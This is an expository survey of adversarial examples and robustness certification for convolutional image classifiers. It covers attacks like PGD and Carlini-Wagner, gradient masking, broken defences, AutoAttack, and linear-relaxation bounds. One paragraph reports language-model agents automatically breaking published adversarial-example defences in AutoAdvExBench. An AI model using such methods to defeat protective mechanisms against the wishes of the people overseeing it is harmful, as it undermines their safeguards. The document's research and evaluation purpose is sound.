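# Certified lower bounds on adversarial perturbations for convolutional networks, and how they compare with attack results

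## The smallest change that alters a prediction, and how it is bounded from two sides

Robustness certification is a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to prove that no change to an image's pixels within a certain distance can alter a neural network's classification of it. The field grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network that classified the original correctly gets the altered version wrong. Attacks find such images and so give an upper bound on the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction, while certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no such image exists within some distance.

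An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Most of the classifiers discussed here are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and, at each position, computes a weighted sum of the values underneath plus a constant. The network applies a non-linear function between these layers, usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(0, y), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) writes one step of such a network as Φʳ = Wʳ ∗ σ(Φʳ⁻¹) + bʳ, where Φʳ is the output of layer r, σ is the non-linear function, ∗ is the convolution, and Wʳ and bʳ are the weights and constants.

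Convolutions are linear, so without ReLUs the network would be a single linear function, and a short formula would give the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction. ReLUs make the network piecewise linear, with one piece for each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. Nearly all the difficulty in finding or bounding this perturbation comes from the number of pieces.

### Adversarial examples and three ways to measure a change

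Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that AlexNet, a convolutional network, classified correctly, and searched for small changes that would make the network assign each one to a class they chose. In their best-known figure, the network classifies every altered image as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

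Their experiments on handwritten digits show that random testing reveals little about such changes. For one small fully connected network, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square) reduced accuracy on the training set to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a convolutional network with random weights has, with high probability, an adversarial example at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d from an input x with d coordinates. For an image of 784 pixels, that is 1/28 of the image's norm, up to a constant. The theorem covers untrained two-class networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It therefore indicates a scale but gives no figure for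 any trained classifier.

To call a change small one needs a way of measuring it. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of amounts added to the pixels. Three norms dominate the literature, and a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels shows how far apart they are:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. A budget of 0.28 lets an attacker move all 784 pixels at once, each by up to 0.28.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. A budget of 0.28 pays for a change of 0.01 to every pixel, or of 0.28 to a single one.
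- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The same 0.28 pays for one pixel moved by 0.28, or for every pixel moved by less than 0.0004.

A radius is therefore meaningful only if the norm is given. The threat model is the set of perturbations an attacker may use, here usually all those up to a given size in one of these norms. The resulting images form a ball around the original. For an image with only two pixels, this ball would be a square for ℓ∞, a disk for ℓ2 and a diamond for ℓ1.

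### Minimum distortion, upper estimates and certified lower bounds

For a given classifier, image and norm, the minimum distortion is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. This is the untargeted version, which allows any other class. The targeted version is the size of the smallest perturbation that produces a class chosen in advance, and the smallest targeted value over all the other classes equals the untargeted one. Proofs usually use the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. The margin is positive at the original image and becomes negative when the rival class scores higher.

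The definition refers to the predicted class, which may be wrong, so a misclassified image also has a minimum distortion. Papers differ on which perturbations count. Szegedy and colleagues kept every altered pixel between 0 and 1, while Boopathy and colleagues allow the whole ball, including points that are not valid images. A proof over the whole ball also holds for the valid images inside it, but the radius it certifies may be smaller than a proof restricted to valid images could reach.

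If an attack finds an altered image that the network puts in a different class, the size of the alteration is an upper bound on the minimum distortion, however crude the attack, because the smallest successful change cannot be larger than one that succeeded. Anyone can check the bound by running the network once on the altered image and measuring how far that image is from the original.

A failed attack does not prove a lower bound. A certified lower bound, or certified radius, is a radius within which provably no perturbation changes the class. The proof must cover every point in the ball, and there are too many to check one by one. Even if each pixel of the 28-by-28 image may change by at most one grey level, there are up to 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or roughly 10³⁷⁴. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, formulates the task as minimising the margin over the ball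 for each rival class. If all these minima are positive, the radius is certified. Most practical methods instead compute a guaranteed underestimate of each minimum, which also certifies the radius if every underestimate is positive. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) remarks that any attack supplies an upper bound, whereas the lower bound "is not easy to find".

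A verifier is a program that tries to certify inputs as robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks (2022)*, another survey, defines a proof method as sound if it proves only true statements and complete if it can prove every true statement. A sound verifier therefore never certifies an input that is not robust, and a complete verifier, given enough time, certifies every input that is. Neither property is of much use alone, since a program that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. A certified lower bound requires soundness. If a sound verifier is incomplete, its failure to certify a radius is ambiguous, because an adversarial example may exist within that radius or the method may be too loose to rule one out.

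### A network with two inputs

A network small enough to solve by hand makes these definitions concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which start at (0, 0). The predicted class has the constant score 1. The rival's score is

ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2),

which is 0 at the start, so the margin there is 1. Each ReLU is either on or off. That makes four cases, and in each of them the rival's score is a plain linear expression.

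| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Rival's score | Smallest ℓ∞ change at which it reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2·x1 | 0.5, for example at (0.5, 0) |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | 0.5, at (0.5, 0.5) |
| off | on | x1 − x2 | 0.5, at (0.5, −0.5) |
| off | off | 0 | never |

The ℓ∞ minimum distortion is therefore 0.5. At 0.5 the two scores tie, and at any larger size the rival score can be higher; by convention the boundary value counts as the minimum. The lower bound also follows from the table. If neither input moves by more than r, no expression in the third column can exceed 2r, so for every r under 0.5 the rival score stays below 1 throughout the square.

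An attack that varies only x2 returns 1.0. With x1 held at 0, the rival's score is ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2) = |x2|, which reaches 1 only at x2 = ±1. The result is a valid upper bound because the class does change there, but it is twice the true value, and the attack's output alone doesn't show this. A search along x1 would have found 0.5.

### Why the exact value is seldom computed

Two ReLUs gave four cases, and a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Each pattern is an easy linear problem, but 300 ReLUs already allow about 10⁹⁰ of them. A solver can in practice rule out many patterns early. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built an exact solver that splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. They often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs settled the rest.

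The solver was tested on networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. At one input point, it found an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05 in 24 seconds, then took 609 seconds to prove that none exists within 0.025. The minimum distortion at that point therefore lies between the two radii, and repeatedly halving the interval would narrow it to any desired precision. At another point, the proof for a radius of 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, about four hours, even though these networks have far fewer inputs than the 784 of a small digit image.

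Complexity results make it unlikely that a cleverer algorithm would remove the problem. Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints and produces outputs that also satisfy given linear constraints. They encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, as a network. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, because an algorithm that solved one of them in polynomial time would yield polynomial-time algorithms for all the others in NP. The standard assumption, written P ≠ NP, is that no such algorithm exists.

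Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out two gaps in the original proof. It set no limit on how many digits the satisfying input might need, and its encoding of true and false as real numbers allowed spurious solutions. They repair both gaps and find that the problem stays hard even with one hidden layer and one output.

Deciding whether an adversarial example exists is also hard, but this does not follow from Katz and colleagues' theorem, which concerns linear constraints in general, because special cases of hard problems are sometimes easy. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that the problem is NP-complete for both targeted and untargeted adversarial examples, in the ℓ∞ norm and the other ℓp norms. Using a smaller ball does not remove the worst-case hardness, since *Complexity of Injectivity and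 Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) establishes it for any input region that contains an open set, however small.

Marro and Lombardi also show that proving that no adversarial example exists is coNP-complete. When an adversarial example does exist, there is a short proof, which is the image itself. Anyone can verify an upper bound by running that image through the network. For lower bounds, no comparably short certificate is known that would work for every robust input, and most complexity theorists believe there is none.

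Even approximating the minimum distortion can be hard. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) define the approximation ratio of a lower bound as the minimum distortion divided by the bound, so a perfect bound has a ratio of 1. They prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for every ReLU network with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, so ignoring the o(1) term, the theorem means that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound within a factor of about nine of the minimum distortion on every network.

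Their proof uses set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element. The network has one input per set, all starting at 0, and its output turns positive only when the inputs raised close to 1 correspond to sets that cover everything. Each raised input adds about 1 to the ℓ1 distortion, so the minimum distortion is very nearly the size of the smallest cover, which was already known to be hard to approximate. The theorem applies only to the ℓ1 norm, a restriction that Li and colleagues omit when they state its consequence.

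Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that approximating the largest output of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. They further show that simply enumerating a network's linear pieces is essentially the best possible general method if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, states that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. The running time of enumeration grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

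All of these are worst-case theorems. They rule out a method that is fast on every network, but the networks in the proofs are artificial. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) adds independent random noise to every weight and constant of an adversarially chosen network. It shows that no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on all such networks, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. Finely tuned weights that training would never produce therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the hardness. However, an adversary still picks the underlying network, and the paper does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

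A lower bound can therefore be close to the minimum distortion on a particular network, even though no fast method can guarantee this for every network. Besides proving their inapproximability theorem, Weng and colleagues give two fast algorithms that compute certified lower bounds without an exact search. One encloses each ReLU between linear functions, and the other bounds how quickly the scores can change.

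## What an attack result shows, and how it can mislead

Most attacks on image classifiers use a gradient to adjust the pixels. The gradient of a score lists how fast that score changes as each pixel changes, and computing it takes about as much computation as running the network a few times. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the weights, which an attack leaves unchanged. Unless stated otherwise, the attacker here knows the weights (the white-box setting).

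Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, divide these attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack searches within a radius ε for any misclassified image. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and returns its size. That size is an upper estimate of the minimum distortion and has the same units as a certified radius. Boopathy and colleagues compare CNN-Cert's bounds with sizes found this way. Fixed-budget results usually appear as empirical robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack.

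### Projected gradient descent

The standard fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test of a defence. It tries to maximise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. The network gets its probabilities from the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. For an ℓ∞ budget the attack runs as follows:

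1. Start at a random point in the ball of radius ε around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α, up if its gradient entry is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Clip any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2, typically some tens or hundreds of times.

In symbols, xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y))), where L is the loss, y the correct class and Π the clipping. Only the sign of each gradient entry matters because an ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel change by the full ε. For an ℓ2 budget, the step is the gradient scaled to a fixed length. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε.

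In the two-input network from the previous section, the attack can succeed or fail depending on where it starts. The predicted class has the constant score 1, the rival's score is ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), and the ℓ∞ minimum distortion from (0, 0) is 0.5. With ε = 0.6 and α = 0.2, consider a random start at (0.1, 0.2). Only the first ReLU is on, so both gradient entries are positive and the attack moves to (0.3, 0.4) and then (0.5, 0.6), where the rival's score is 1.1 and exceeds the predicted class's score. From (−0.3, 0.1), both ReLUs are off, so the rival's score is flat at 0, the gradient is zero, and the attack never moves. This flat region covers a quarter of the square, so a single run has a one-in-four chance of missing the adversarial examples that exist. With ten random starts, the chance that all of them land in the flat region is below one in a million.

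Restarts are therefore a standard part of PGD. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were nearly the same, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better solutions than PGD. They also said their runs could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

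### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed the best-known minimum-norm attack. For a target class t, it minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , 0 ).

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the score of class i, and the ℓ2 version squares the norm. The term f is zero when the target scores at least as high as every other class and positive otherwise, so minimizing the sum trades off the size of the perturbation against how far the target's score falls short of the highest.

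The constant c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation small and changing the class. If c is too small, the objective is lowest when the image is left unchanged, and if it is too large, the size of the perturbation has little effect on the search. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but above 1 the perturbations grew with c. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to look for the smallest c that works. Their tests used 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps each. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they write each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimise over w, which can take any value.

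The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient reduces the change to one pixel at a time. When the changes to two pixels are nearly equal, the search alternates between them. The attack therefore replaces the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ, and lowers τ by 10% each time all changes are below it.

These choices have a large effect on the result. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f and found that the worst, cross-entropy, produced three times as much distortion as the best. Cross-entropy had been the usual choice until then. On the same CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool, an earlier minimum-norm attack, needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.85, while their attack needed 0.17 when aimed at the easiest target class. Taking DeepFool's figure as the network's robustness would have overestimated it by at least a factor of five.

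### What success and failure prove

Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and PGD then finds adversarial perturbations within radius ε for 400 of them. The network's empirical robust accuracy is 50%. The perturbations prove that the network is not robust at ε on those 400 images. For the other 500, we know only that this attack, with these settings, found no adversarial perturbation. The true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 50%, and a better attack can only lower the upper end. How misleading a failed attack is depends on how often attacks miss perturbations that exist, which an exact solver can measure on small networks.

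### How near attacks come to the true minimum

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with Reluplex, the exact solver described in the previous section. They trained a fully connected MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. They also made an adversarially trained copy, which learned to classify adversarial examples that PGD generated throughout training. They did 90 runs per network and norm, one for each of nine target classes on each of ten images. Each run started from the perturbation the attack had found, and Reluplex then searched for a smaller one until its upper and lower limits on the smallest perturbation's size were within 0.001 of each other.

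| Network and norm | Runs that finished | Mean size found by the attack | Mean minimum | Average improvement over the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

For the standard network under ℓ1 only six runs finished, too few to be informative.

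An average gap of about 12% is small, and Carlini and colleagues take it as support for Mądry's conjecture. But many individual results were much worse, with the true minimum 30% or 40% below the attack's figure. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled in a poorer local minimum. Descent found the true solution when the researchers moved the starting point slightly towards it. Random starting steps did not help much, so restarts, the usual safeguard, would have done little to reveal these errors.

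The 12% also comes from an easier subset of the runs. The attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 in the 38 finished runs on the standard network, against 0.063 over all 90, so the solver tended to finish when an adversarial example was close to the input. The gap in the other 52 runs is unknown.

The same experiment gave a rare proof that a defence had worked. On the 35 runs that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the mean minimum distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack results alone would have given almost the same factor (0.042 to 0.18), but they could not have ruled out that the training had merely made the attack less effective. In 7 of the 35 runs, the trained network was less robust than the original, by 12.8% on average.

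Marro and Lombardi repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. They took about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained three architectures in three ways on each dataset. On every image they ran six attacks, including PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, as well as uniform random noise. They kept the smallest perturbation that any of the seven methods found and compared it with the exact minimum from the MIPVerify solver. With thorough attack settings, the seven methods together overestimated the minimum by an average of 4.09% for MNIST and 2.21% for CIFAR-10. With faster settings, the figures were 4.65% and 2.04%. The thorough settings came within 1/255 of the minimum for 98% of the CIFAR-10 images and 80% of the MNIST images. A step of 1/255 is the smallest that an ordinary 8-bit image can represent.

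A straight line fitted to the attack distances also explained over 99% of the variance in the exact distances, so one could correct most of the overestimate on networks like these. The choice of attacks in the pool mattered more than their number. The fast settings took about eight hours on a desktop machine, whereas the main experiment, including the exact solver, used about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster.

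These results hold for networks that an exact solver can handle. Marro and Lombardi's networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and their normally trained CIFAR-10 networks classified only about half of the test images correctly, while larger networks of the time reached 95%. Marro and Lombardi also left out the cases that MIPVerify could not solve to optimality, 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, and the attacks may have done worse on those. The results suggest that a good pool of attacks usually comes close to the minimum on small ReLU networks that have nothing in them to disrupt gradients. It is unknown whether this is also true of networks a thousand times larger. There is good evidence that standard attacks can fail completely on networks with misleading gradients.

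### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients if they are useless for finding adversarial examples that do exist. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give a minimal example in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Rounding an undefended network's final scores to a very fine grid hardly changes its predictions or its adversarial examples, but it makes the gradient zero or undefined everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow.

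Scaling can have the same effect. Multiplying both scores of the two-input network by 1,000 changes neither its predictions nor the minimum distortion of 0.5. At (0.1, 0.2), the starting point from which PGD succeeded earlier, the scores are now 1,000 and 300. The softmax probability of the rival class is about e⁻⁷⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes exactly zero. PGD would then fail, even though the network is no more robust than before.

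Something similar happened with defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It trains a network with the scores divided by a constant, such as 100, and removes the division when the network is in use. Carlini and Wagner found that the network compensates by learning much larger scores. The sum of their absolute values, averaged over inputs, rose from 5.8 to 482, and gradients were rounded to zero. Their attack works on the scores directly, without the softmax, and succeeded on every image. On MNIST it needed an average ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.18, compared with 0.16 without the defence. Rounding was not the only cause of the earlier failures, because FGSM still failed when the scores were scaled back down. Carlini and Wagner could not explain this result.

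A network can also learn to mask its gradients without being designed to. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with ε = 16/255. The network correctly classified 71% of unaltered test images, 77% of images attacked by FGSM at 8/255, and none of those attacked by PGD at that radius. In networks of this kind, the loss rises sharply very close to the image and then falls along the same direction, so a single long step overshoots the peak. Higher accuracy under attack than on unaltered images is an obvious warning, but a reader who saw only the 77% would have no reason to doubt it.

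*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists several checks for a misleading attack result. One-step attacks should not beat iterative ones, and attacks without gradient access should not beat attacks with it. A larger budget should make an attack more successful, and an unlimited budget should let it succeed every time, since it could replace the whole image. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. A defence that fails one of these checks has probably broken the attack without removing the adversarial examples. Passing them all is weaker evidence that the attack worked properly because, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge, the checks may not cover every case.

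### The record of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. Some used operations with no useful derivative, such as preprocessing steps meant to clean the image. Others added randomness, which makes any single gradient unreliable, or passed the image through so many repeated computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

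Attackers can work around each of these forms of gradient masking. For an operation without a derivative, the attacker runs the real network forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If the operation is a cleaning step that returns roughly its input image, the approximation can be the identity function. For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. For vanishing or exploding gradients, a change of variables avoids the long computation. With these techniques, Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defences that masked gradients and partially broke the other. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, and its network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with the original claim.

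Two years later evaluations had improved, and nearly all papers proposing new defences included adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and broke them all with existing techniques. Often a paper had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues chose each defence to illustrate a different idea, so the thirteen are not a random sample and don't give a failure rate for defences in general. But they chose the defences before knowing the outcome, and they reported all thirteen results.

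One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, was built to mask gradients. It replaces the ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which values survive, so the scores jump constantly, and the gradient at a point describes them only in a small region around it. The original evaluation used gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy. It found 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 when the method was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step to smooth out the jumps, and after 100 steps accuracy was 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have done far better, so adding k-Winners-Take-All had made the network less robust, although the original attacks made it look about as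 strong.

### AutoAttack, a standard minimum test

Designing a new attack for every defence takes expertise and can still produce weak tests. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduces AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. The step starts at 2ε, and at set checkpoints the attack halves it if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point so far. One version maximises cross-entropy. The other targets nine rival classes in turn, using a loss that divides the gap between two scores by another difference of scores, so if a defence multiplies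 all its scores by 1,000, the factor cancels. The remaining two attacks are FAB, a minimum-norm method, and Square Attack, which makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

The variety of attacks turned out to be necessary. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy version of the attack but 0% against the version with the rescaled loss. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79% to 20%.

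Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models that make no random choices. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. In the exception, the ensemble's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from a variant of PGD with 180 restarts. Some rankings reversed, because the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, while that of a later defence fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. An MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero.

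An MNIST network trained for certification kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3, and a verifier had already proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. A stronger attack could therefore lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.64 points. Most of the other models had no such proven lower bound.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test, and k-Winners-Take-All illustrates why a tailored attack may also be needed. The full AutoAttack ensemble reduced its accuracy to 18.5%, far below the 52.4% reported for that version of the model, but the tailored attack of Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to almost zero.

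### How reliable evaluations are now

AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). A common test makes results easier to compare, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes robustness evaluations as particularly sensitive to how the attack is configured and implemented.

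Cinà and colleagues measured how large that effect can be. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ran 102 attacks, under the same limit on computation, on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. It scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result any of them achieved across a range of radii. Croce and Hein's self-adjusting PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Two teams could report the same attack on the same network and reach very different conclusions about the network's robustness. Because the score is relative to the other attacks, even 100% would not show that an attack had found the smallest adversarial perturbation.

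Gradient masking also still occurs. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews recent work on testing, cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and loss weighting. It also cites evidence that defences which clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, had looked stronger than they were because the tests used flawed gradients. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes more than a decade of defences that adaptive attacks later broke. It counts adversarial training among the few that have held up, though this training lowers ordinary accuracy and gives little protection outside the threat model it used.

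Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how far language models could automate them by giving the models the code of published defences to break. One agent broke 75% of simplified, exercise-style defences but only 13% of the real ones, and an agent with a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Language models have improved so much since those results, from March 2025, that current agents would probably break more. If so, robust accuracies are likely to fall where they have held up mainly because nobody spent the time on a tailored attack.

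## Computing a lower bound with linear relaxations

Certification methods bound the margin over a whole ball of images by passing ranges or formulas through the layers instead of single pixel values. These ranges or formulas always enclose the true values, so the lowest margin they allow cannot exceed the true minimum.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network. Under an ℓ∞ budget of r, a pixel with value x can take any value from x − r to x + r. For a unit that computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, the upper bound uses the maximum of each input with a positive weight and the minimum of each input with a negative weight, and the lower bound does the opposite. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the range [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. Repeating these two steps layer by layer gives a range for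 the margin and takes roughly twice the computation of running the network once.

The two-input network from the earlier sections has hidden units z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. The predicted class has a constant score of 1, and the rival class has a score of ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). If both inputs stay between −r and r, both hidden units lie in [−2r, 2r], both ReLUs lie in [0, 2r], and the rival's score is at most 4r. The margin is at least 1 − 4r, which is positive for r below 0.25. Interval arithmetic therefore gives a certified lower bound of 0.25, half the minimum distortion of 0.5.

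The rival's score never reaches 4r, because the first ReLU equals 2r only at x1 = x2 = r and the second only at x1 = r, x2 = −r. Interval arithmetic computes a separate range for each ReLU, which loses the fact that both depend on x2. The same error gives x − x the range [−2, 2] when x lies between −1 and 1, although x − x is always 0.

In a real network, many units in a layer depend on the same pixels, so this error recurs at every layer, and wider ranges in one layer widen those in the next. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe interval bounds as requiring little computation but typically loose. Their software still computes them first, because doing so quickly identifies many of the ReLUs that stay on or stay off throughout the ball.

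### Two lines around each ReLU

A method can keep track of shared inputs by storing a formula for each unit instead of a range. The weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need approximating. A linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with a linear upper bound and a linear lower bound that hold for every input z in a known range [l, u].

If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on and outputs z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and outputs 0. The replacement is exact in both cases and loses precision only when l < 0 < u, where the ReLU could be on or off.

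For such an undecided ReLU, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This inequality holds because the ReLU is convex, so a line between two points of its graph lies on or above the graph between them. This line is also the tightest linear upper bound, because any other must be at least 0 at the input l and at least u at the input u, and so lies on or above this one over the whole range.

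Any line az with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 is a valid lower line, since az ≤ 0 when z is negative and az ≤ z when z is positive. Increasing a makes the line more accurate for positive inputs and less accurate for negative ones, so no single choice is best for all inputs.

Fast-Lin, the first of the two algorithms that Weng and colleagues introduced, uses the slope a = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. They chose this slope for speed, because it gives the upper and lower bounds on any unit the same coefficients. The bounds then differ only in their constants, so one backward calculation gives both.

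Several of the same researchers later developed CROWN, described in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018). CROWN lets the two slopes differ and chooses the lower slope, a, separately for each ReLU. It sets a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. For an input range of [−1, 3], the upper line is 0.75(z + 1), and the possible lower lines compare as follows.

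| Lower line | Area between the two lines | Error of the lower line at z = −1 | Error of the lower line at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75z (Fast-Lin) | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| z (CROWN's choice here) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The parallel lines are 0.75 apart over a range of width 4, so the area between them is 3. With the lower line z, the region is a triangle with a vertical side of length 1 at z = −1 and its tip at z = 3, so its area is ½ · 1 · 4 = 2. In general, the parallel lines enclose an area of |l| · u, and CROWN's choice encloses ½ · min(|l|, u) · (u − l). CROWN's area is smaller unless u = |l|, when the two areas are equal.

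The area rule is a heuristic, since a smaller area does not guarantee a better bound on the margin. If the worst case for the whole network has this unit at −1, the Fast-Lin line is closer to the true value there than CROWN's. The rule therefore needs experimental support. Zhang and colleagues compared Fast-Lin and CROWN on 100 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, leaving out misclassified ones, with a random target class for each image. On a fully connected MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 units, CROWN raised the average certified ℓ∞ radius by 21%, from 0.00823 to 0.00997. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it raised the radius by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169. The gains for ℓ1 and ℓ2 were similar. Computing time per image rose from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds on the first network and from 9.0 to 16.7 seconds on the second.

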